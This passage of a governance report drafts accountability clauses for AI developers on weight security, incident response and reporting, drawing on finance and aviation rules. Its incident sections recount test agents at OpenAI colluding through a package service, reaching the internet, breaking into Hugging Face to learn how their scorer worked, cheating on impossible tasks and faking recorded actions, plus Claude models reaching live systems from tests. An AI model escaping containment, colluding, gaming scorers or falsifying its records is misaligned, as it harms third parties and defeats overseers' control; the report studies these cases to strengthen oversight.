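> The holder of part one is responsible for writing the security goal and the rules that protect model weights and training methods, keeping the register of copies, and testing whether the company follows the rules. This holder is also responsible for any matter that part two does not clearly cover. The holder of part two is responsible for applying the rules wherever the company trains, studies or runs models. This includes deciding which researchers and AI systems need access, keeping their number as low as the work allows, and not opening any cluster until the holder of part one has confirmed in writing that it meets the rules. If research and infrastructure have different leaders, the holder of part two must supervise the other leader's work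 on these matters. Each holder must tell the other within one working day of learning that a rule has failed or that someone has broken it.

The divided version describes more accurately who makes the decisions. It also gives the head of research a personal reason to refuse unnecessary access, which complaints from a security chief may not do. Part two combines research with infrastructure to stay within the FCA's usual limit of two managers.

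Responsibility can be divided between a manager who sets the security rules and one who decides who gets access, but each can then blame the other. If a researcher copies weights through a tool that the rules should not have allowed, the second manager can blame the rules, and the first can blame the decision to give that researcher access. A single manager would have to answer for both. Since a theft is irreversible, giving one manager the whole responsibility is probably the better default, but only at a company where the security chief can stop a research team's access. If the chief executive would always overrule the security chief, dividing the responsibility is fairer and may also be safer.

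### Two incidents in October 2026

Cathedral is a security startup whose founders once worked for DOGE, the US government's former cost-cutting office. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays a Washington Post story, reports that Cathedral's AI agents entered Anthropic's internal systems in under twelve hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal chat messages.

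Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had seen limited data from its IT, sales and human resources systems, but said that the intrusion had not compromised weights, source code or users' conversations with its models. Its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic blocked the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. It also said that the startup had broken Anthropic's rules for outsiders who look for security flaws, while Cathedral said that it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

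A duty covering only the weights would not have applied to this intrusion. The single-holder draft would cover it under (e), because the agents came in through outside software, and also under (b) if any of the transcripts or messages discussed training methods. Whether any did is not publicly known. The holder could point to the monitoring and the quick response, but she would also have to explain why the monitoring caught only part of the activity. The intrusion alone would not show that she had failed. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told reporters that connecting outside applications to corporate systems is an enormous problem for everyone.

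The divided draft makes the security chief responsible for business software by default. She would write the rules for it, but the draft gives her no power over the sales and human resources managers who bought it. The single-holder draft works better here because it lets her supervise whoever runs the software.

In the other case, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI found a recording device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The criminal complaint alleges that an OpenAI engineer had been near the room about six times that month without authority to use it. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one after finding the device, and the FBI says it recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

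The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the arrested man was charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal, adds that he had worked on a product team since July 2025 and that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

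If the allegations are true, this case involves (b), because executives' conversations may reveal training methods or security plans, and (e), because the conference room was a physical space that needed protection. It does not involve (c), which covers access to the weights. A regulator would ask the holder whether anyone searched sensitive rooms for hidden devices, as Anthropic planned to do in 2024, and who decided that an executive conference room did not need a camera. Facilities managers often make such decisions without thinking of them as AI security, so the holder's power to supervise them matters.

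The case also shows why (f) requires a list of excluded attackers. Prosecutors allege that the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets his wife and son used to leave the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage. No court has decided whether the engineer acted for a government. But a goal with Anthropic's 2025 exclusions would not cover an insider who did, and a board that approved such a goal ought to know that.

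### Accepting a known shortfall

Every developer will know of security weaknesses that it has not yet fixed, some of which will take months of engineering to fix. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), a public record of its security goals, is unusually open about this. In May the company postponed a study of extremely secure research systems from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on broader security improvements. In October it judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of the project, but it had put little effort into the matching physical security controls "in favor of other work".

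Anthropic's current goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The company could therefore meet the goal with some items unfinished, and outsiders could not tell how serious the unfinished items were. The public record gives reasons for each change, which is more than most companies offer, but it does not identify who accepted the remaining risk or when that acceptance ends. Anthropic also promises to report noteworthy departures from the protections, but generally only in its next risk report, which may be six months away.

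The security chief should not be able to accept a security shortfall alone, because she may be tempted to hide her own failure and often lacks the money to fix it. The head of research should not make the decision either, because looser security usually makes research faster. The chief executive should be able to accept a shortfall for a short period, after which the decision should pass to the board. They control the budget and can also reduce the exposure by postponing training or removing copies of the weights. The following clause, written for this report, could be added to either draft.

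> If the company does not meet its security goal for a model, the holder responsible for that goal must record the gap within two working days of confirming it. The record must state which attackers could exploit the gap, which copies it affects and when the company will close it. The chief executive may accept the gap once, for up to 90 days, on conditions that reduce the exposure. Only the board may extend that period, or accept any gap that could let an attacker copy a model's complete weights. If nobody with that power accepts the gap within five working days, the company must remove the affected copies or cut off access to them. The holder must immediately tell the holders responsible for release decisions and for the safety framework, and must tell the regulator in confidence within five working days. The company must give the record only to people who need it. An accurate record does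 not by itself show that the holder breached this responsibility.

A written list of weaknesses would be valuable to a thief, and lawyers may advise managers not to create one. Limiting who can see the list reduces the risk that it reaches a thief. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its security roadmap with all full-time employees, which lets them notice a broken promise but would also show a dishonest employee where the defences were weak. Details of open gaps should probably be shared with far fewer people. The clause's last sentence addresses the lawyers' concern by making it safer for managers to record a gap than to leave it out.

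Suppose a new cluster opens in December before its software can require two people to approve direct access to the weights. The gap would let one dishonest engineer copy a complete model, so the chief executive cannot accept it. The board accepts it until 1 March, provided the company keeps its most capable model off the cluster and gives only 12 engineers direct access. In late February the software is still not ready, and the head of research wants to move the most capable model onto the cluster. The holder responsible for release already knows about the gap. The board must decide again, and either refuse the move or take responsibility for the larger risk.

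## Responsibility for incident response and reporting

An AI developer's controls can fail in ways other than theft, as when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems in July 2026. After any such failure, someone has to notice it, decide how serious it is, contain it, tell the authorities and anyone affected, find the cause and correct it. These stages need different skills, so different teams tend to handle them, and a warning can fail to reach the team that needs it.

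### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents could fetch software through an internal package service, but they were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. Some had accidentally impossible tasks, and many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

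The timeline below follows OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI describes most of the staff by function without naming their teams, so the last column is partly inference.

| Date | What happened | Where responsibility went |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no handover to security |
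| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test | From security back to evaluation, after on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The package service failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | From infrastructure to security |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed on a rebuilt service | From security to evaluation |
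| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nowhere, because OpenAI had not detected the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to check on its own data | To security, which did not yet suspect OpenAI's models |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence of the agents' role. OpenAI told Hugging Face and stopped the tests | From security to a company-wide response that reported to executives |

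The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's internal systems.

The responders on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, had worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know on 5 and 6 July that the board existed or why the messages mattered. They blocked the weaknesses they had found and tests resumed, but agents were back on the internet within about a day. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN panel's account, write that engineers who saw unauthorised traffic in May understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

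### Noticing and classifying

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems. If each case appeared in one record, a reviewer who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 3% chance of finding any of the four. Sabin reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. The duty to notice incidents therefore has to include searching old records and cover tests that contractors run.

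Someone then has to decide whether an event is serious, and the on-call engineer is badly placed to do this alone. She may be looking at one alert at three in the morning, without knowing what another team saw a month earlier, and the test she would interrupt may belong to a more senior colleague. She can judge how urgently to act, but if she can also close the event as minor, nobody else may look at it.

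OpenAI is now writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Either item would have covered what the internal team saw in May. A list like this works well for behaviour that a company has already seen, but someone still has to judge the cases that nobody anticipated.

### Stopping the activity

OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts is stricter than its practice in June. Its monitoring system pages staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building software to end a test if nobody answers. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

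The company also plans to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, arrange notices to affected companies and approve a restart. Its published plan is to identify the teams that must take part. A prescribed responsibility would go further by requiring a named person, because a team that shares the power to stop an activity can spend the first half-hour of an incident working out who should use that power.

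Some dangerous industries let whoever sees a problem stop the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's production line, which any worker can halt by pulling a cord, and the "stop-work authority" that American rules give workers on offshore oil installations. Nobody may punish the worker for stopping. An AI developer could let any employee stop their own team's test, but letting someone outside the team halt a training run across a whole data centre would invite mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to give that power to a trained deputy on duty at all hours.

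Control over the restart matters just as much, since the serious harm came after OpenAI had contained the first compromise and resumed its tests. Stopping everything can also be hard. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

### Reporting deadlines

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the deadlines for AI developers. The EU deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

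| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
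| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Any of these incidents that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents under a law that Kodama and Chen describe as otherwise quite similar to California's | 72 hours |

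In California, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable under the access category only if someone dies or is injured, by which time the thief may have had the weights for months. The Code makes the theft itself reportable. It also requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of resolution.

OpenAI's incident fits California's definition awkwardly. Nobody died, so the closest category is deception. METR found that agents had successfully faked some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but this test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The law also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and experts could reasonably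 disagree about whether it did. The intrusion looks more like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. However, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype, and the Code mostly concerns models that companies sell in Europe. It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the incident under either set of rules.

### When the company becomes aware

These deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, not when the incident occurs. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's periods begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The choice of date makes a large difference. OpenAI's responders knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, and 15 days later, on 20 July, they had evidence that agents had attacked Hugging Face.

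| Deadline | Counting from 5 July | Counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| New York, had its law applied (72 hours) | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU Code, for a cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 10 July | 25 July |
| California (15 days) | 20 July | 4 August |

The takeover on 5 July may not have met any of the three definitions. But a report by 10 July would have reached the authorities the day before agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers. The right question for a supervisor to ask at that point would have been whether the tests had restarted.

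SB 53 does not specify whose discovery counts as the company's. If only an executive's knowledge counts, a company can delay its deadline by keeping executives uninformed, and one that never searches its old test records may never face a deadline. If any employee's knowledge counts, the deadline may pass before anyone with authority has heard of the event. The second rule is harsher but gives the company a reason to pass information up quickly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 has useful wording: its 72-hour reporting period could also begin when the developer learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

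Companies have legal reasons to hesitate before recording or reporting an incident. By late August, as Sabin reported, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents. An internal note from May calling the agents' behaviour serious would help anyone suing the company. The European Commission's Code tries to reduce this fear by recognising that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also warns that relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of an incident, so the company has to start keeping records beforehand.

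### The money laundering reporting officer

Employees of British banks have long had to tell their firm's money laundering reporting officer if they suspect that a customer's money comes from crime. The officer compares the suspicion with whatever else the firm knows and decides whether to report it to the National Crime Agency. Under industry guidance, the officer must make this decision without direction or approval from colleagues. An officer who has reasonable grounds for suspicion but fails to report can face up to five years in prison.

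If another manager holds the FCA's financial crime duty, that manager supervises the officer and can check that the officer has enough staff, sees the right records and works promptly. The manager should not decide whether to report a particular customer. Leaving that decision to the officer takes it away from the department that would lose the customer. It also means that one person sees suspicions from different branches, and OpenAI had no such person between May and July.

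A well-known drawback of the arrangement is over-reporting. British authorities receive more than 800,000 of these reports a year, and critics have long complained that many are defensive, because an officer risks much more by failing to report than by reporting too much. A regulator supervising only a few AI developers could cope with some unnecessary reports, but it would do better not to copy the criminal penalty.

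Banks also have more time than AI developers. If a bank asks the agency's permission to make a suspicious payment, it normally holds the payment until the agency consents or seven working days pass without a refusal. AI agents that hack can do harm within minutes. An AI developer therefore needs one person who can stop an activity immediately and another who can decide, over the following hours, whether to report it.

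### Investigating and correcting

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders to investigate within days, but the terms were narrow. Three investigators spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI tools that METR describes as often unreliable. The warnings in May and OpenAI's own response were outside the scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. As a result, the investigation revealed much more about why the agents attacked than about why staff let the tests continue. METR also acknowledged that it had been aware of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions. If companies had a legal duty to admit investigators, they could not refuse a future investigation.

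The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR now wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need enough access to run the models and study their training data.

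The cause of the OpenAI incident is disputed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, treats the incident as a warning about agents whose goals conflict with human intentions in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel adds that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and sidelined corporate liability.

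Tucker and colleagues make the stronger argument about 27 June, when people understood what the agents were doing and left the test running. But correcting only oversight would miss part of the problem. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools failed. The security chief can rebuild a network, but only the head of research can change what training rewards, so whoever leads an investigation needs the power to assign corrections to both.

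### A model clause

The following clause is an original draft and does not come from any law or company policy.

> The holder is responsible for managing the company's response to any event in which a model causes or could have caused severe harm, leaves its permitted environment or deceives the people controlling it, and to any theft of or tampering with model weights. This covers models in training, testing, internal deployment and public use, including tests that contractors run. The responsibility includes (a) keeping one log of these events, to which every employee can add; (b) searching test and usage records at least every three months for unnoticed events; (c) containing each event and preserving the evidence; (d) telling anyone affected within 24 hours of identifying them; (e) investigating the cause, with independent investigators if the event is serious; and (f) assigning each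 correction to a named holder, with a deadline, and checking the result. The holder must keep a deputy on duty at all hours. The holder or the deputy may suspend any model, test or training run, or cut off its network access, without approval. They must do one or the other if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about an escape or an attack on outsiders is false. They may lift the suspension if the alarm proves false. Otherwise, only the holder responsible for release decisions may allow a restart, after reading a written account of the cause and of every related event in the log. The company must appoint a reporting officer, who alone decides whether an event is minor and whether to report it to an authority. The holder must supervise the officer but may not direct these decisions. The officer must not belong to a team that trains, tests or sells models. For reporting purposes,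 the company becomes aware of an event when any employee or contractor who trains, tests, runs or secures models has reasonable grounds to suspect it. If a monitoring system raises an alert that would give such grounds, the company is treated as aware one hour later, even if nobody has read the alert. The officer must report a suspected serious event on time even if the facts are incomplete. A report is not an admission of fault. The company must not penalise anyone for a suspension or report made honestly on the information available, even if it proves unnecessary. This responsibility does not include the planned withdrawal of a model or the prevention of theft, each of which the company must assign to a named holder.

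A regulator could apply the rule on awareness to its own deadlines, but it could not change what "discovering" means in California's statute. The rule would also be unfair if it made the holder liable for every contractor who kept quiet. The reasonable steps test reduces that risk, because a holder who made the log easy to use and trained people to use it would have a good defence.

Under this clause, the team that saw the message board on 26 May would have logged it, and the reporting officer would have decided whether it was minor. The officer might still have decided wrongly. But when the security alert came on 27 June, the officer would have had two related entries from two teams. The deputy could not have let the test continue on the ground that it did not need to stop. The alarm was accurate, so the deputy would have had to suspend the test or cut off its network access.

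The largest difference would have come on 7 July. The holder responsible for release decisions would have had to read about every related event, including the message board, before approving the restart. He might have approved it anyway, since the rebuilt service had new protections and the agents went on to exploit flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. But he would have known that the agents were cooperating and had already reached the internet once, and he could have asked for proof that they were now isolated from each other. On 17 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, the holder would have had a reason to check the company's test records for signs that its own models were involved, as well as to ask whether its data was safe.

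### The cost of false alarms

Most alarms will be false even if the monitoring is good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer runs 10,000 tests a month and an agent escapes in 5 of them. Its monitors catch 90% of the escapes and wrongly flag 1% of the other tests. They will raise about 104 alarms a month, and only 4 or 5 of them will be real.

About one alarm in 23 is therefore real. If a suspension would prevent all the harm from an escape, suspending immediately is worthwhile when that harm would be more than about 23 times the harm from the suspension. Suspending one test leaves some computing power idle and annoys a researcher, so almost any intrusion into another company's systems would be harmful enough to justify it. Suspending a training run that occupies a whole data centre could cost millions of dollars, and a single unverified alarm would often not justify that.

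A short check improves these odds considerably. If the deputy can rule out 90 of the 100 false alarms within 30 minutes without dismissing any real ones, nearly a third of the remaining alarms will be real, and a suspension is worthwhile if the harm from a real incident would be more than about three times the loss from suspending. But agents keep working during those 30 minutes. For large training runs, the deputy can use the clause's less disruptive option, which cuts off network access while the computation continues.

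Some drawbacks are harder to quantify. Staff who get three false alarms a day start to ignore them, and a team whose tests are repeatedly suspended may look for ways around the monitors. Suspensions can also delay the safety findings that a release decision depends on. When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, it accepted that its strict new controls would slow research while it fixed the flaws. Such a slowdown will be harder to defend in a year without incidents than it was in the week after an intrusion, so the person who orders a suspension needs written protection beforehand.

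The protection covers honest mistakes, but it should not prevent the company from learning from them. If one monitor causes most of the false alarms, the holder should have it repaired, and a deputy who often misreads alerts may need more training. The company could also move that deputy to other work if it could show that the reason was a pattern of poor judgement and not one expensive shutdown.

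Suspending a model that the public uses needs more care, because customers may include a hospital or an emergency service. The deputy could often switch them to an older version or turn off only the dangerous function, and the company should test both options in advance. If neither works, the deputy has perhaps half an hour to decide whether a possible attack justifies cutting customers off.

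## Who in a lab should hold each responsibility

The four draft clauses on release, capability assessments, model security and incidents only partly settle who should hold each responsibility. The clause on capability assessments, for example, bars anyone who leads research or product from holding it, but doesn't specify which other executive should. Even a well-worded duty achieves little if its holder has no budget for it or will lose a bonus by carrying it out.

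### The four roles in the EU Code of Practice

Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice is the closest existing text. Signatories agree to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company. The European Commission presumes a company has done so if it fills four roles as follows.

| Role | Who holds it | What the holder does | Why it is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee | Supervises how the company assesses and limits severe risks | Its members do not work for the executives they question |
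| Ownership | Executives who run research or product | Manage the risks from their own work and the response to serious incidents | They can change the work |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive with no responsibility for research or product, such as a chief risk officer | Conducts risk assessments, and helps and checks the owners | This executive has no launch to protect |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate | Tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate | The auditor did not design or run it |

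Banks call a similar arrangement the three lines of defence. Business units manage their own risks, risk and compliance staff check the business units, and internal auditors check both.

Suppose a model gives too much help with a dangerous virus. The head of research can retrain it, so that person should be responsible for fixing the problem. But retraining delays the launch, so an executive who does not depend on the launch should measure whether the retraining worked. That executive may be attached to a test her own team designed, so an auditor can tell the board if the test no longer measures anything useful.

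The four roles describe how a person relates to a risk but do not settle who makes a particular decision. The heads of research and product could both own the risks from one model without either knowing who approves its release. Another weakness is that risk owners manage the response to serious incidents. They can stop the work fastest, but they also lose most if the company treats an event as serious, so the draft clause on incidents has a separate reporting officer decide whether an event is serious.

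### The FCA's table of posts

The FCA generally expects the holder of an executive duty to be the most senior person who manages the area, or the most senior below the chief executive. In April 2026 it added an annex that lists, for each duty, the posts most likely to suit and those it would find harder to justify. The annex identifies posts by number, but this selection uses their titles.

| Duty | Most likely to suit | Harder to justify (examples) |
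|---|---|---|
| Managing stress tests | Finance chief, risk chief | Head of internal audit, head of compliance, operations chief |
| Protecting the independence of the risk function and overseeing its performance | Chair of the board's risk committee | Chief executive, finance chief, risk chief |
| Developing and maintaining the business model | Chief executive | Chair of the board, head of compliance, operations chief |
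| Acting as whistleblowers' champion | A non-executive director | Chief executive and most other executives |

The risk chief is a good choice to run the stress tests but a poor one to protect the independence of the risk function, because he runs that function and depends on the chief executive for his job. An AI developer's safety chief is in the same position, so she can manage capability assessments, but a director should guarantee her independence by approving her appointment, pay and dismissal.

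The annex is guidance, and the FCA accepts that a combination it calls harder to justify may be right for a particular firm, though it may ask for the reasons. Where a post appears in neither column for a given duty, the firm has to identify the most senior person managing that area. A regulator of AI developers should copy this flexibility, because it would have much less experience than the FCA of which posts work. It should also copy the accompanying warnings that a firm should group related duties and should not give one manager more than that person can handle.

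### Aviation's accountable manager

European rules require an airline to appoint an accountable manager, who must have the authority to ensure that the company can pay for all its operations and carry them out as the rules require. Other named managers, who answer to the accountable manager, run flight operations, crew training, ground operations and aircraft maintenance. American rules have a similar post, the accountable executive, who must control the money and staff that the airline's operations need.

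Because the accountable manager controls the money, they cannot blame the head of maintenance for late inspections if that person asked for more engineers and did not get them. The FCA expects holders to have sufficient resources, but it does not require one person to control the budget for all holders.

At an AI developer, the scarce resource is often computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control future, much more capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". A safety chief who lacks computing power could be unable to run the necessary tests, however well their duty is worded. The following clause adapts the aviation rule. It was drafted for this report and does not come from any law or company policy.

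> The chief executive is responsible for ensuring that every holder has the staff, money, information and computing power needed to carry out their responsibility. The chief executive must answer a holder's written request within ten working days. If the chief executive refuses, the holder may take the request to the board, which must record its decision and reasons.

The clause makes any refusal of a safety team's request visible and ties it to a named person. It does not guarantee that safety teams get everything they ask for, nor should it, since they can overestimate their needs like any other team.

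### Who leads the developers now

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director. His sister Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board, so an executive leads the body that supervises executives. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, which gives the board some independence, but a committee chaired by an outside director would still be better suited to the oversight role.

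Daniela Amodei also manages several executives who might hold duties. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August and reports to her (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Rahul Patil also reported to her when he became chief technology officer in October 2025. Ami Vora took over product in January 2026, after Mike Krieger moved to a new division, Labs.

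Sources disagree on who holds the main safety post. NeuronFeed's online profile *Jared Kaplan* lists Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024. Brinsa's November 2026 account names Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. The profile may be out of date. But McCandlish was working on large-scale training in late 2025, and if he still is, either man would combine a scientific post with the job of checking risk, which the Code's bar on responsibility for research is meant to prevent.

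The officer's duties also span more than one of the Code's roles. Under Anthropic's rules, the officer approves decisions, oversees the policy, reviews major contracts and receives reports of non-compliance. One person therefore makes decisions, monitors them and hears complaints about them. Anthropic reduces this conflict of interest by letting staff report to at least one executive outside the officer's line of command. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

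At OpenAI, Sam Altman is chief executive, and Mark Chen was chief research officer in mid-2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Jakub Pachocki has been chief scientist since 2024, so a duty assigned to "the head of research" could plausibly fall to either Chen or Pachocki. Dane Stuckey became security chief in October 2024. In August 2025 Fidji Simo became chief executive of applications, in charge of products and reporting to Altman. The board's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to the Code's oversight role. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it in October 2025.

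Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In June 2025 the lab's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also became chief AI architect for all of Google. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab and its chief AGI scientist, led its AGI Safety Council in 2025. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg made Alexandr Wang chief AI officer in mid-2025, in charge of a new AI division.

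A regulator could not safely assign duties by job title across these companies. It would have to ask each company what an executive can approve, refuse and pay for. There are also many candidates. In *Anthropic*, an organisation chart from May 2026, Palazzolo counted 64 people with power at a company of around 3,000 employees. A responsibilities map would name perhaps seven or eight of them.

### An allocation for a hypothetical lab

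The table below applies the FCA's method to the four draft clauses for a hypothetical independent developer with 3,000 employees. The developer's heads of research, product, security, safety and policy all report to the chief executive, and most of its directors are outsiders. The table is an original proposal, and "open" marks a post that the regulator would neither recommend nor discourage.

| Duty | Chief executive | Head of research | Head of product | Security chief | Safety chief | Policy chief |
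|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, deployment and training decisions | Suitable: usually decides already | Harder: would approve the team's own training runs | Harder: the company judges this person on sales | Harder: an expert in only one of the risks | Harder: would decide on her own advice | Harder: cannot judge the evidence |
| Capability assessments | Harder: would produce the evidence for his own decision | Harder: would test the team's own work | Harder: a bad result delays a launch | Open: independent, but an expert mainly in hacking tests | Suitable: has the testers and no product to launch | Harder: lacks the expertise |
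| Security of model weights | Harder: the controls have to bind him too | Harder alone, but suitable for the access part of a divided duty | Harder: strict controls slow the product team | Suitable: runs most of the controls | Open: independent, but does not run the systems | Harder: lacks the expertise |
| Incident response | Open: can stop anything, but cannot be on call every night | Harder: the cause may lie in training | Harder: a suspension reduces sales | Suitable: has staff on duty at all hours | Open: many incidents begin in her own tests | Harder: has a reason to limit bad publicity |

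The main reason to choose the chief executive in the first row is that, at OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive already has the final word or shares it. If the company named a deputy, the deputy would still ask the chief executive first, and the signed record would hide who really made the decision. Under the draft clause on release, only the board can reverse a refusal when the chief executive holds the responsibility.

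There is a serious argument for naming a deputy instead of a founder chief executive. A founder who owns a large part of the company gains from an early release even if no bonus depends on it, and the people who advise him on safety depend on him for their jobs. A deputy with modest shareholdings would gain less from an early release. I expect such a deputy would have little real power at most current developers, but a company would have a good case for naming one if it could show that the chief executive had let several of the deputy's refusals stand.

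The Code would make the head of research an owner of risk. The table is compatible with that, because the head of research remains responsible for the risks of the team's daily work. It is harder to justify letting the same person also approve giving more people access to the team's models.

The security chief holds two of the four duties, which is a heavy load and a conflict of interest. If a thief copied the weights, she would investigate her own failure. The incident clause already requires independent investigators for serious events, and the company could move incident response to an operations chief if it has one with staff on call. Giving it to the safety chief would create a different conflict, because incidents can begin in capability tests, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

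The safety chief would normally be responsible for both the safety framework and the capability assessments. Maintaining the framework includes checking that teams have completed each required step, so she would be checking her own tests. Internal auditors or outside evaluators should check that the tests were completed instead. Alternatively, a large developer could appoint a separate head of evaluations who is senior enough to refuse a request from the head of research.

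### Labs inside larger groups

Google, Meta and SpaceX develop frontier models alongside many other businesses. The head of the AI lab in such a company may not control the lab's budget or computing power, and other divisions may put the lab's models into their own products. If Google's search division adds a new model to search results, a release duty that binds only the lab's chief executive might not cover that decision.

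UK banking rules offer a partial solution. A person at a parent company who has significant influence over how a bank is run may need approval as a senior manager of the bank, under a function for group executives. An AI regulator could likewise require that someone at the level that controls both budgets and release channels hold the responsibility, even if that person has never worked in the lab.

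The other solution is duty (ee) in the FCA's table, which applies to overseas firms with UK branches. Its holder must pass regulators' correspondence to the firm's governing body and, as appropriate, to the parent and ultimate parent. This stops a parent from claiming that the branch never passed on a warning. A similar duty would be useful for a lab whose safety staff hear a regulator's concerns while executives on another continent set the launch date.

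### Founders and informal power

Founders can have power that an organisation chart does not show. At Anthropic, a company owned by seven co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, though not on the directors whom the trust elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust together with employees. One of these founders may therefore hold an ordinary research job and still have a say in who runs the company.

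Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the filing leaves Mann out of the voting group, although Anthropic says it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Only insiders could judge whether he has more or less influence over a given model than the seven. A rule based on votes would miss him, and whether a rule based on the word "founder" covered him would depend on which document the regulator read.

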